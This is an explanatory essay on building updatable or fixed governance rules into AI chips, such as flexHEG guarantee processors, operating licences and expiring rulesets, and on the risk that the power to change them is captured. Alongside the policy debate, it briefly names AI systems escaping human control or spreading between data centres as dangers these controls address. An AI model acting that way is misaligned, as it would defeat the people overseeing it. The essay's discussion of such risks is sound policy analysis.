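# Fixed or updatable rules on AI chips, given the risk that the power to change them is captured

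## What makes a chip rule fixed or updatable

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that trains large AI models or runs the finished ones. The best known are the graphics processors, or GPUs, that the American company Nvidia designs. In recent years researchers have proposed building rules into such chips, such as a limit on how many can work together or a requirement to report the largest jobs. Some proposals would fix the rules when the chip is made, while others would let an outside body rewrite them after the sale to keep up with new risks or a new treaty. Rewriting is contested because whoever can change the rules on other people's chips may also be able to stop those chips from working, and in ten years that power may be held by people who were never meant to have it.

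Chips attract this attention because they can't be copied like files. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms spread easily, whereas a chip is a physical object that one party can withhold from another. A frontier developer may need more than 100,000 chips for a single training run, the long computation that produces a model. Few companies can supply them. Nvidia leads in design, TSMC leads in manufacturing, and ASML is one of the few companies that make the manufacturing equipment. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule that applied only to them would not affect the chips in phones and washing machines.

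### How a chip checks an update

Firmware is the low-level code that operates a device's components, beneath the operating system and the programs a user installs. An AI chip typically has several components with their own firmware. An owner can freely replace ordinary software, but firmware is often harder to replace. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that a device with a feature called Secure Boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature.

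This kind of signature uses two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret, and the chip stores the public key. To issue an update, the manufacturer runs the new firmware file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. The manufacturer then combines the fingerprint with the private key to make the signature, and sends the file and signature together. The chip computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. If it doesn't, the chip rejects the file. Only someone with the private key can make a signature that passes, and knowing the public key is no practical help in forging one.

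The scheme has two weaknesses, and designers address both. An owner who could replace the stored public key with his own could sign any firmware he liked, so the key has to be in memory that nobody can modify. Old firmware also stays validly signed forever, including versions with security flaws or looser rules. Rollback protection blocks these versions by keeping a number in the chip's secure memory and running only firmware with a higher version number.

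A chip can also require several parties to sign an update. Petrie and Aarne outline a check in which the chip holds the public keys of *n* approved parties and accepts an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it. If the approved parties were five governments and three had to sign, no two of them could change the rules by themselves.

A restriction on computing can be ordinary firmware, or a file of settings that the firmware reads. Updatable rules are restrictions that a chip enforces and that a message with the right signatures can replace after sale. The update authority is the person, body or group of bodies whose signatures the chip requires. A fixed-function mechanism has no update authority, because the manufacturer sets its behaviour and no signed message can change it later.

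### Three forms of capture

Checking a signature establishes only which key signed the update. The check that Petrie and Aarne set out counts valid signatures from the approved list and returns yes or no. It does not test whether the signers acted freely, lawfully or in anyone's interest but their own. This is why capture is a concern. Capture means that a faction, official, company or government gains control of the update authority and uses it for its own power.

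Capture can be lawful, even if some later use of the keys is not. For example, a party could win an election, appoint new heads to the agency that holds the keys, and have them sign rules that favour its friends.

Capture can also be unlawful, as when officers stage a coup or an official copies the keys and signs updates without authority. Courts and colleagues can then at least point to a broken rule, though they may notice too late for that to help.

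In the remaining form of capture, the keys stay with their holder, who is pressured into using them. Many chip proposals have the manufacturer do the signing, and a government can order or threaten a manufacturer. The best-known precedent comes from phones. Apple's chief executive publicly fought the FBI over its push for access to iPhones after a mass shooting, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* recounts. A chip maker might find it harder to refuse, because an administration could threaten to block its exports. The US Commerce Department can block or allow advanced chip exports without any input from Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

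Different forms of capture call for different defences. For example, better locks on the room where the keys are stored would stop a thief, but they wouldn't prevent an election from changing who controls the keys.

### Can the rule change, and does the chip need consent?

Arguments about chip rules often confuse whether a rule can change after the chip is sold with whether the chip needs an outsider's continuing consent to run. A chip can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, and four examples cover these combinations.

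Take first a permanent limit on cluster size. A cluster is a group of chips with fast connections between them, and today's training methods need very large ones. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", an idea they credit to earlier work by Kulp and others: the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, and each chip can exchange data at high speed only with the others in its pod. Links to the outside are slow, which makes it difficult to join many pods into one training cluster. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, mentions a version of the idea that would hold outside traffic below one gigabyte per second. Nobody can raise or lower such a limit later, and the pod runs without anybody's permission. (O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which a regulator could move up or down after sale. That is a different animal, although both limit cluster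 size.)

With an optional update, the update authority publishes new signed rules, and owners choose whether and when to install them. A chip with the old rules keeps working without the authority's consent.

An operating licence is the reverse case. It is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip will not run, or will run only at reduced capacity. In O'Gara and colleagues' design, each licence allows a certain amount of computing. A meter on the chip counts the work, for instance in clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out, a throttle slows the chip or shuts it down until the owner loads another licence. Each licence names the device it applies to, so the owner can't use it on a second chip, and carries a serial number that must be higher than the last, so the owner can't use it twice. The rule that the chip needs a licence to run at full capacity may stay the same for the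 chip's whole life, but the issuer has to keep granting new licences.

An expiring ruleset has both properties. Once the rules pass their end date, the chip locks or falls back to a restrictive mode until the owner loads the current replacement. The owner therefore has to accept the update to keep using the chip normally. Petrie and Aarne get the same effect by tying updates to licences. Each licence specifies a minimum version of the rules, and the chip stops if its version is older or if it has run too long without a fresh licence. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore new rules for up to three months. None of this requires an internet connection, since the licence can arrive by any channel.

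| Example | Can the rule change after sale? | Does the chip need continuing consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent limit on cluster size | No | No |
| Optional update | Yes, if the owner installs it | No |
| Operating licence | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Expiring ruleset | Yes | Yes |

A standing kill switch is an outside party's continuing ability to stop chips it does not own from working, and it exists because the chips need that party's consent to run. A licensing body whose rule never changes still has one, because it can stop signing licenses. A captured authority that can issue only optional updates has much less power, because owners can choose not to install terrible rules. An expiring ruleset gives whoever controls it the most power, since they can withhold the next version or rewrite it. No captor can change the fixed pod's limit after manufacture, but everyone is also stuck with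 the number its designers picked.

Real chips would not fit the table's rows so neatly. Consent comes in degrees. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance, and some designs include a baseline ruleset, a minimum of permitted computation that no update can remove. A chip can also move from one row to another. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for existing chips that makes them require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. If an owner voluntarily installed such an update, the chip would then require authorisation whether or not the owner still agreed to it.

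### Verification and enforcement

Verification lets an owner prove what a chip did, while enforcement makes the chip refuse to do something. Suppose a law or treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than that number of operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025.

Under verification, meters in the chips count the operations, and each chip signs its count with its own private key. This reverses the roles in an update, because the chip signs and the regulator checks. The developer gives the signed counts to the regulator, which checks them against the chips' public keys. The chips don't stop a run that exceeds the limit, but the regulator finds out, and it is then up to inspectors, courts or other treaty members to respond. Regulators mostly lack even this ability today. Ansari observes that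 the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

Under enforcement, the chips halt at 10^26 operations. A developer could get around this by saving the half-trained model and restarting it as a "new" job, so Petrie and Aarne suggest a compulsory delay before a chip may load a saved model. They calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer trying to reach 10^27 operations in steps would need ten restarts and at least thirty months.

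Verification and enforcement make different demands on the hardware. For verification, tampering only has to leave traces that an inspector will find. Enforcement needs a casing that disables the chip before its owner can remove the restriction, because some owners won't mind being caught. Optional updates are enough for verification, since the chip can report which version of the rules it checked against and anyone who distrusts an old version can say so. But an owner who wants to escape an enforced rule won't install the update, so proposals for updatable enforcement tend to include licences or expiry dates. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, separates the two functions but uses them together, with operating licences intended partly for cases where a chip's user refuses to take part in a legally required verification.

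### What exists, and what is in dispute

The dispute centres on a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Its guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its activity against the rules, while a secure enclosure, or casing, detects tampering and disables the chip. The rules arrive as signed updates. The original memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), lists many possible rules, including ones that would cap the size of a training run, check that a developer has left out certain kinds of data, or make standard safety tests part of any sufficiently large run.

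FlexHEG is a proposal, and according to the memo, a consolidated effort could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. In April 2026, Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use and still put flexHEG in the class "requires R&D", which he defines as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He gave the same grade to off-switch circuits built into the chip, and the lowest grade, "speculative", to chip-level limits on networking, such as the fixed pod. So a fixed rule isn't necessarily easier to build than an updatable one.

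Many of the necessary components are ordinary commercial technology. CNAS notes that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with much of the required functionality, which iPhones use to block unauthorised apps. Intel also sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But as of early December 2026, no major AI chip is publicly known to enforce updatable governance rules. Nvidia stated in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, from August 2025, that its GPUs do not have kill switches and should not have them. This is the company's own claim about its products, made with a market to protect, and it doesn't cover other manufacturers. It is, however, consistent with what Ansari found in the research literature.

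Nvidia does offer monitoring through its Fleet Intelligence service, which can report where GPUs are. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as a small program on the customer's machines that sends data about the chips to a cloud service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reported that the service could not disable chips or alter their behaviour, and doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since customers could decline to use it. At the end of November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The announcement includes no power to switch a chip off. In early December, Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on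 Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the Chip Security Act had been cleared for inclusion in the annual defence bill. As Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) explains, the act would let the authorities locate diverted chips but not deactivate them, though one of its sponsors plans a bill next year that would require operating licences.

The argument is therefore mostly about hardware that nobody has yet deployed, and there are three positions. The first is to give chips updatable rules, with an update authority designed to be hard to capture. The second is to build only permanent single-purpose mechanisms, whose behaviour no later holder of power can change. The third is to build no such power over compute at all.

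## The case for rules that can be changed after sale

Most of the published case for updatable rules comes from four people. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, had the original idea for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). He developed it with James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann, his colleague at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, and a longer interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), set out the idea in August 2024. ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, published in 2025. All four wrote the overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). Petrie and Aarne wrote the technical volume and *International Security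 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which gives the most detail on who would sign the updates.

Petrie and colleagues start from a problem of trust between states. Suppose the United States and China both conclude that training runs above a certain size have become too dangerous. Each might be willing to stop if it could be sure the other had stopped too. But an inspector thorough enough to confirm this would also see the rival's most valuable secrets, and it is hard to find an outside body that both governments would trust with that access. They want the chip itself to do the inspecting instead. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, so it can read what goes in and out. It can then sign a statement that a model took fewer than, say, 10^26 operations to train, without revealing anything else about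 the model. The design would be open source, so that each government's engineers could search it for backdoors.

The memo requires that there be no practical way around the check that doesn't also wreck the chip, and that decision-makers have as much flexibility as possible "without retooling the hardware". The guarantee processor is therefore a small general-purpose computer, which can run rules that nobody had thought of when the chip was made. It would run a terrible rule just as reliably, so a lot depends on how rules are installed.

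### One update, step by step

Aarne and Petrie describe a basic configuration that they consider simple and probably workable. A small set of "approvers", most likely major states or groups of states, has authority over updates, and their public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. Suppose the approvers are the United States, China, and a bloc of smaller countries that signs as one. Aarne and Petrie suggest such a bloc to give smaller states a reason to join. Every chip in the scheme runs version 7 of the rules, which caps training runs at 10^26 operations and expires at the end of March. In February the approvers agree on version 8, which keeps the cap and adds a compulsory safety test for any run above 10^25.

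The approvers publish the source code. Petrie and colleagues suggested in the interim report that a chip's owner could compile the firmware from that code to check that the official file contains what the approvers claim. All three approvers then sign the file, and any one of them can stop it by refusing.

The owner loads the file, and the guarantee processor checks the signatures, counting only one per approver. Once it has all three, it installs version 8. Rollback protection then prevents that chip from running version 7 again.

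Version 8 also contains an expiry date. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the rules last three months, so a version the approvers sign at the end of February expires at the end of May. A clock inside the device tracks the date, and the chip locks if the rules expire before a newer version is installed. The approvers can choose a different lifetime with each update. Aarne and Petrie would start with about one month, while people are still finding bugs, then lengthen it as the firmware becomes more stable. They would shorten it again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

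Suppose it is late May and talks on version 9 have failed. The approvers can sign an extension, which gives version 8 a later expiry date without changing its rules. An extension needs fewer signatures than a change of rules. If a majority is enough, any two of the three approvers can keep the world's chips running while the dispute continues.

### Why the owner can't decline

The expiry date makes this a forced update, and it is the most contentious part of the design. An alternative is to let owners install updates when they like, have each chip report its version, and leave other states to punish anyone who falls behind. Aarne and Petrie think this could work in some cases, but they see ways to cheat. If chips allow rollback, a state can report that it has installed version 8 and then secretly go back to version 7. If chips block it, a state can wait until everyone else has installed version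 8 and then have the only chips that can still break the new rule.

Petrie and colleagues had considered a gentler option in the interim report. Up-to-date chips could be designed not to work with out-of-date ones, or not to send them the most advanced models. This would avoid locking anybody's hardware, but Petrie and colleagues weren't sure it would give owners a strong enough reason to update.

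Sending a "stop" command to chips that fall behind on updates would not work either, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the message. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. An expiring ruleset is a permission of this kind, so forcing updates also creates a permanent kill switch.

### How one approver can hold everyone hostage

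Unanimity is meant to make rule changes difficult. A faction that captured one approver could not impose new rules, because the other approvers would have to sign them too. In exchange, Aarne and Petrie accept that the approver least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be, and that adding approvers slows everything down.

But because the rules expire, without an extension mechanism an approver's refusal to sign would eventually lock every chip in the system, including those in hospitals and banks that have nothing to do with the dispute. The approver could use that threat to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie single out an approver that has secretly learned to bypass the locking mechanism on its own chips. It could then turn off everybody else's chips by withholding its signature, while keeping its own running.

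Extensions are their remedy, but someone has to decide how many signatures an extension needs. If one is enough, no approver can make demands of the others by refusing to sign. However, an approver could publicly agree to a strict version 8 while secretly signing an extension of version 7 for some of its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that version 8 existed. If an extension needs two signatures out of three, cheating this way takes two approvers, but two approvers can also act together to make demands of the third.

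| Signatures needed for an extension (of 3) | Approvers needed to extend old rules in secret | Approvers needed to block every extension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

The same trade-off holds for any number of approvers. With *n* approvers and *e* signatures needed, *e* of them can cheat and *n* − *e* + 1 of them can shut the system down. These numbers add up to *n* + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. The last column matters most for capture because it gives the number of approvers someone must control to stop everyone's chips.

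Aarne and Petrie suggest some partial fixes. Chips could prove which version they are running, although a government might claim that the chips it can't account for were lost in transit. Each approver could also keep its signing key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details of that idea to further research.

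They also consider whether the veto could be desirable. If advanced AI threatens everybody, perhaps its development should require the consent of every major power. A state that is falling behind could then use its veto to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. The veto would be easier to accept if it applied only to chips used for AI research and development, while the chips that run finished models in hospitals and banks kept working under simpler rules.

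Another option is for states to vote without vetoes, with a rule change needing *k* of *n* votes. A state could then block a change by itself only if it held more than *n* − *k* votes. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist a smaller share, because the others could then combine against them, for example by throttling a type of chip or AI model that mainly one country uses. They also acknowledge the opposing view that a large majority should be able to restrain a single state that is becoming too powerful.

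### Ten minutes or three months

Dalrymple suggested in a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), that rules should be updatable much faster, perhaps every ten minutes, so that the mechanism could also serve as an emergency response to an AI catastrophe. The authority would broadcast signed rules continuously, and a data centre could receive them through a data diode, a connection that physically lets data in but not out.

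If a dangerous AI system were spreading from one data centre to another, the authority could sign an emergency rule at once, but an owner with a valid older ruleset could ignore it for up to three months, until the old ruleset expired. For the emergency rule to bind unwilling owners within ten minutes, it would have to be delivered quickly and the old rules would also have to expire within about ten minutes, although Dalrymple doesn't spell this out in the talk.

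A ten-minute lifetime would make the hostage problem much worse. The three governments would have to sign almost 13,000 times in 90 days. They couldn't hold talks each time, so they would have to delegate the signing to a duty officer or an automated system, and a captor would need to control only that officer or system. Victims of a hostile refusal to sign would have almost no warning, whereas a three-month lifetime would give them weeks, on average, to negotiate or find a way around it. The emergency brake and the long-running treaty are different uses of the same mechanism, and the treaty doesn't need expiry anywhere near this fast.

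### Why build in the power to change rules at all?

Proponents' most basic argument for updatable rules is that nobody can specify the risks in advance. Petrie and colleagues describe all the dangers they discuss as speculative to some degree. The dangers range from terrorists using AI to build weapons, to systems escaping human control, to one state gaining a decisive lead over its rivals, and they require quite different rules. A location check might help with smuggled chips but would not stop an unsafe training run in a registered data centre. The best rule for a given danger may also change. For example, researchers might discover that some ways of building models are much safer than others. It would then make sense to block large training runs only for models built in the risky ways, but a chip that could only count operations could not apply that rule.

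People will also look for ways around whatever rule comes first. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a "mixture of experts", a system made of several neural networks, each of which handles some of the inputs. A developer facing a cap on the size of a single model could train the networks separately and combine them later, and each chip would run only a modest, legal job. Regulators could adjust the cap to account for this, but on chips already sold they could do so only if the rules were updatable.

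This argument seems strong to me where the chip can observe what matters, but weak elsewhere. As Petrie and colleagues point out in the overview, a chip searching software for security holes can't determine whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. Updating the chip's rules would not enable it to tell the difference.

Updatable rules could also help governments respond faster to a crisis. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add built-in flexHEG hardware to all the leading chip designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they add another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the new generation makes older chips useless for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. Governments frightened by an AI disaster would probably want an agreement within months. If the hardware were already in their data centres, they could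 negotiate the rules and then send them as an update.

Petrie and colleagues imagine the hardware being introduced for ordinary reasons. Companies want to protect their models from theft, and the US government wants to know where exported chips end up, so both want chips that can prove what they are and what they have been doing. These chips are already in place when the major powers later agree on rules, perhaps after a serious incident, and nobody has to settle what the rules should be before then.

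But the hardware is late. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for deployment at scale by 2027, because AI developers might still be using data centres built between 2025 and 2030 well into the next decade. In April 2026 Ansari still classed it as lacking a working prototype. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, a later essay by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes a three-year programme costing around $30 million, which would produce a mature prototype that industry would still have to turn into a product. Changing the firmware or replacing the network cards of existing machines would be quicker, but existing chips have weaker protection against tampering. The argument from timing is sound but limited, because every year of delay makes it more likely that the crisis will come before the new chips are ready.

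Updatable rules also raise the question of who holds the keys before there is a treaty. Proponents answer that an update can change the list of approvers as well as the rules. Dalrymple calls this having "a quorum to change the quorum". A chip might leave the factory with a single approver, such as the US government. After a treaty, that government would sign an update that replaced its key with a list of five states and required four of them to sign any later update. Dalrymple presents this as a way for control to pass from one state, or a few, to many without anyone having to make new chips.

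This would be very useful, but the state with the only key would have to choose to share it when that key may have become extremely valuable. Four captured or intimidated members of the five-state group could also sign an update that returned all control to a single state. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to restrict later updates irreversibly, which could prevent this, but Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judge such restrictions probably infeasible for early versions. They add that there is little guarantee that those in power would agree to limit themselves in this way.

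Updatable rules can also be repaired. The guarantee processor can see everything that enters and leaves the chip, so both hackers and rule-breakers could exploit a flaw in it. Ammann and Dalrymple list patching newly discovered vulnerabilities among the main reasons for updatability. A flaw in a permanent rule lasts for the life of the chip. Petrie and Aarne apply this argument even to their own side's safeguards. If a flexHEG chip had a permanent fallback ruleset, they argue, nobody could fix a flaw in it without the cooperation of the owners, some of whom would prefer to leave it unfixed.

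For the first generations of chips, at least, being able to patch them seems close to essential. The overview that Dalrymple co-wrote rejects the idea that anyone could justifiably trust the system to be nearly flawless before wide use in the real world. Dalrymple is unusually optimistic about software, though. He cites a project that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2013 to 2017 as proof that engineers can write systems with no exploitable bugs by verifying the code mathematically. If he is right, the need for patches would shrink over time, weakening one of the arguments for updating. But he is less sure about physical attacks.

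The last argument is that an enforced ruleset would make it harder for states to abandon their commitments. A state can withdraw from an ordinary treaty overnight. Aarne and Petrie argue that it can't leave an enforced ruleset so suddenly, because it can't rewrite the rules on its own chips without the other approvers. It could still leave gradually by making new chips without guarantee processors, but this would take time and the others could react. No single state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Aarne and Petrie think the persistence of these commitments could do a lot for international stability. Without it, a state that is militarily powerful but falling behind in AI might feel pressure to use its military advantage while it still had one.

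A permanent rule would bind states just as firmly, however, so persistence alone is no reason to make rules updatable. Unlike permanent rules, updatable ones let states amend a binding agreement without dissolving it, but Aarne and Petrie themselves describe a danger in this. A state that had found a way to defeat the restrictions on its own chips could veto any loosening of the others' restrictions and remain the only state free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of being restricted while a rival is not could make an enforced ruleset unacceptable to many key states. They lean towards agreements based on verification as more stable, because a state that caught another cheating could drop its own restraint at once.

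### What owners would get in return

Dalrymple designed flexHEG with chip owners in mind as well as governments. In his talk he divides control over a computer into three parts, using terms from information security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the owner's data, integrity means that nobody else can alter it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop the owner from running a computation. The owner keeps control of confidentiality and integrity, but the governing authority gets some control over availability because it must be able to block forbidden computations.

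His first condition is therefore that the authority must never be able to use the chip for covert surveillance, whatever firmware the chip later receives. Everything has to work on a machine that sends no data out. Even a location check could use signed satellite broadcasts, which the chip would receive without transmitting anything. He also insists that the chip may block computations only under openly disclosed policies. The authority could keep some material confidential, such as the contents of a security test, but it must have no secret way to shut down a company's workload.

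The 2025 overview also proposes keeping the circuit that disables a chip after tampering physically separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A malicious update might lock a chip, but it couldn't make the chip burn itself out.

These conditions would give owners valuable protection against a secret shutdown, but much less against an authority that acts openly. Captured approvers could publish a properly signed rule that slows their opponents' favourite type of model, and still fully meet the disclosure condition.

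Dalrymple's original idea would also have kept owners safer than what the group now considers practical. Chips would have enforced the rules entirely by themselves, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. Singling anybody out would have been hard, because a rule would have applied to friends and enemies alike. But Petrie and colleagues concluded that chips can't check many important rules without outside information, and that early models would need occasional physical inspections. Inspectors need a register of owners and addresses. If the authority also issues licences to individual devices, it could turn off one company's chips and leave its competitor's running.

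In the same overview, they say the best way to preserve the spirit of the original idea is probably to use flexHEG for verification, with no mechanism for forced updates and perhaps with commitments that owners voluntarily take on for a fixed period. So the people who developed the forced-update procedure in most detail have reservations about it. They regard it as one configuration of the hardware, for a world in which detecting violations afterwards would be too late.

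### The admission about abuse

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global regime for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". Aarne and Petrie also warn that some configurations would give the governments in charge a great deal of power, which they could use for their own interests instead of for security.

Aarne and Petrie propose several defences. Governments could write limits on the use of the system into national law or even constitutions. Enforcement would apply only to specialised AI chips, never to personal devices. If chips needed operating licences, a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so an owner's chips would be turned off only if all of them refused. A new restriction would need every approver's agreement, so in both cases it would take a consensus to harm an owner. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a minimum amount of computation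 that would always be permitted, though they expect this to be very hard to build into early versions. If governments used the chips only for verification, they would gain no new power to block computations.

Their broader reply is that refusing to build flexHEG wouldn't leave the world free of such control. The proposal assumes that AI could turn out to be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and major governments are unlikely to adopt it unless they come to believe this. The argument depends on a prediction by Petrie and colleagues, who expect governments that do believe it to impose some form of oversight anyway. The interim report describes how this might work. Only licensed cloud companies may buy powerful chips, and the government orders those companies to monitor and control their customers. Inspectors visit data centres, and developers file long reports about their work. The proponents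 argue that open-source chips that reveal very little and are jointly controlled by several states would be better for privacy and the rule of law.

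## The case against building any standing power over compute

Suppose the first holders of the keys are honest and the chips do exactly what the published code describes. People who would build no such power at all can grant both points. They object to leaving the power in place for whoever comes next. No single critic makes the whole argument, but assembled from several of them it goes like this:

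1. The ability to stop other people's AI chips is a very large power.
2. Nobody knows who will hold it in ten or twenty years.
3. Once the chips carry it, it will be hard to remove.
4. Someone who misused it could use it to stay in control.
5. So nobody should build it.

The fifth claim follows from the first four only if the power is also more dangerous than what it was built to prevent, and many proponents who accept much of the list would dispute that.

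### A large power that is hard to aim

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by thedavidsj, argues that control of compute would be such a large power because the controls would have to be severe and because whole industries need compute. The author, who claims a leading role in advising the US government on AI chip exports, spent months looking for a technical mechanism that could block only the excessively risky uses of chips while preserving nearly everyone else's privacy and freedom, and came to believe that there probably isn't one.

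The essay argues that AI chips are general-purpose, so controlling how people use them means watching the users. This makes chips different from uranium, which people who favour tight controls sometimes compare them to. Uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the supply without monitoring what anyone does with the electricity.

The flexHEG proposal in effect denies this. Its designers think a guarantee processor can check one property of a job, such as the number of operations, and reveal nothing else. They may well be right for a cap on training runs, and most owners would never come near the cap. But a cap blocks large runs, and size is only a rough guide to danger. The essay's objection gets stronger as the rules come closer to judging what a computation is for, and on a chip with updatable rules, the people who sign later updates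 decide how far the rules go in that direction.

### Unknown holders and new purposes

In a thought experiment that Salon (2013) reprinted, Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, imagines a government that puts compulsory cameras in every home and switches them on only with a warrant. Officials follow the law scrupulously for many years. Sanchez thinks this good record is beside the point, because the cameras are still there when worse people take office. Likewise, an authority that could update the rules on AI chips would still have that power when worse people took it over, even if its first decade had been spotless.

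Power over chips can be put to new uses even if the same people keep it. In the 2024 op-ed *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Jai Vipra warns of function creep, the spread of a rule or technology beyond its original purpose. For example, police may get facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. Vipra argues that with effective controls in the chips, a government could shut down any computing it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of companies that compete with its favourites.

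A power expands more easily when each use takes little effort. In Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010), Sanchez quotes someone whose team answered police requests for GPS locations. After the company put the tool on a web page, the police made 8 million requests in about a year, which the team could never have handled by hand. Sanchez concludes that a system's technical design often limits surveillance as much as the law does. Chips that need a licence would remove a similar practical limit, because a government could stop them by not signing a file instead of having to send people to seize the data centre.

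The worry about creep also comes up in the debate over the Chip Security Act, the American bill on locating diverted chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies to critics that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The Senate version required no kill switch, but it did commission research into something close to one. Luke O'Grady, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, points to a section that orders two departments to study ways of modifying how illicitly acquired chips function. If the study favoured additional mechanisms, the government could make them compulsory within two years, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

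Even rules limited to specialised chips may spread to ordinary computers. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander collected readers' objections to his defence of a plan for regulating AI chips. One reader predicts that manufacturers will design chips just below the legal threshold, that these will become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators will then widen the definition until it covers nearly every computer. Others reply that AI chips are easy to recognise from their specifications, and that training on ordinary graphics cards costs about ten times as much. Their answer seems fair for now, but under the plan, governments might have to cap sales of consumer hardware, or have the chips redesigned so that they couldn't train AI, if production were heading for about twice its current level.

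Proponents don't claim to know who will hold the power in future, so they would divide it such that several governments would have to become abusive at once, and they suggest writing limits on its use into national law. Sanchez would trust the legal limits less. In Lehigh University's *Digital Privacy Expert Warns of Threat of an Authoritarian State*, he doubts that the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, will check abuse, because courts have responded slowly to new technologies. Dividing the power is a better defence, but how much better depends on how governments treat such powers in practice.

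### Getting rid of it again

The analogy between cameras and power over compute leaves out that AI chips go out of date, while cameras stay on the wall until somebody takes them down. If manufacturers stopped including the feature, most of the power would be gone within about four years, based on Petrie and Aarne's figures for how fast older chips stop being useful for frontier work. This is a good reply to the claim that the power would be hard to remove.

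Manufacturers would need permission to stop building this power into new chips, and whoever holds the power will have a say in that. Abolishing it sooner, on chips already in use, would take a final update that removed the expiry date from their rules. Under Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, every approver must sign such an update, so one captured government could preserve the power over everyone's chips. Destroying the keys wouldn't free the chips, because the rules would expire with nobody able to renew them, and the chips would lock. If updates were optional, owners could keep using their chips under the last rules they had installed.

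Vipra therefore wants policymakers and civil society to resist the controls before they exist. In earlier fights over software, dissident programmers could write an open alternative, but making chips requires enormous amounts of money and heavily guarded intellectual property, and only a few companies do it. The most advanced chips all depend on American technology in their supply chains, so the US government could impose controls worldwide by making them a condition of export.

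Vipra also expects the controls to miss their intended targets. China and others would invest more in their own chips, as they did after earlier export restrictions, and those chips would have no American controls. The government would still have its new power over whoever kept buying the controlled chips and, if Vipra is right, those buyers would mostly be Americans and their allies, not the intended targets.

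### Using the power to keep it

thedavidsj fears that compute control could produce a permanent authoritarian society, which might plausibly be worse than human extinction because it could contain vast suffering. The essay considers this especially likely at a time when democracies are weakening, since abusers would meet less resistance. It doesn't describe how control over chips would keep a ruler in office.

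If chips need individual licences, a government could entrench itself by denying them to an opposition newspaper, a rival's donors or a province that voted against it, while keeping its own police and propaganda systems running. At present this would hurt its opponents but not be decisive, because people can still organise, campaign and strike using ordinary computers, which the flexHEG proposals leave alone. It would matter far more in an economy where AI did much of the work. Proponents want the power because they think AI may become that important, and if they are right, entrenchment is a more serious risk too.

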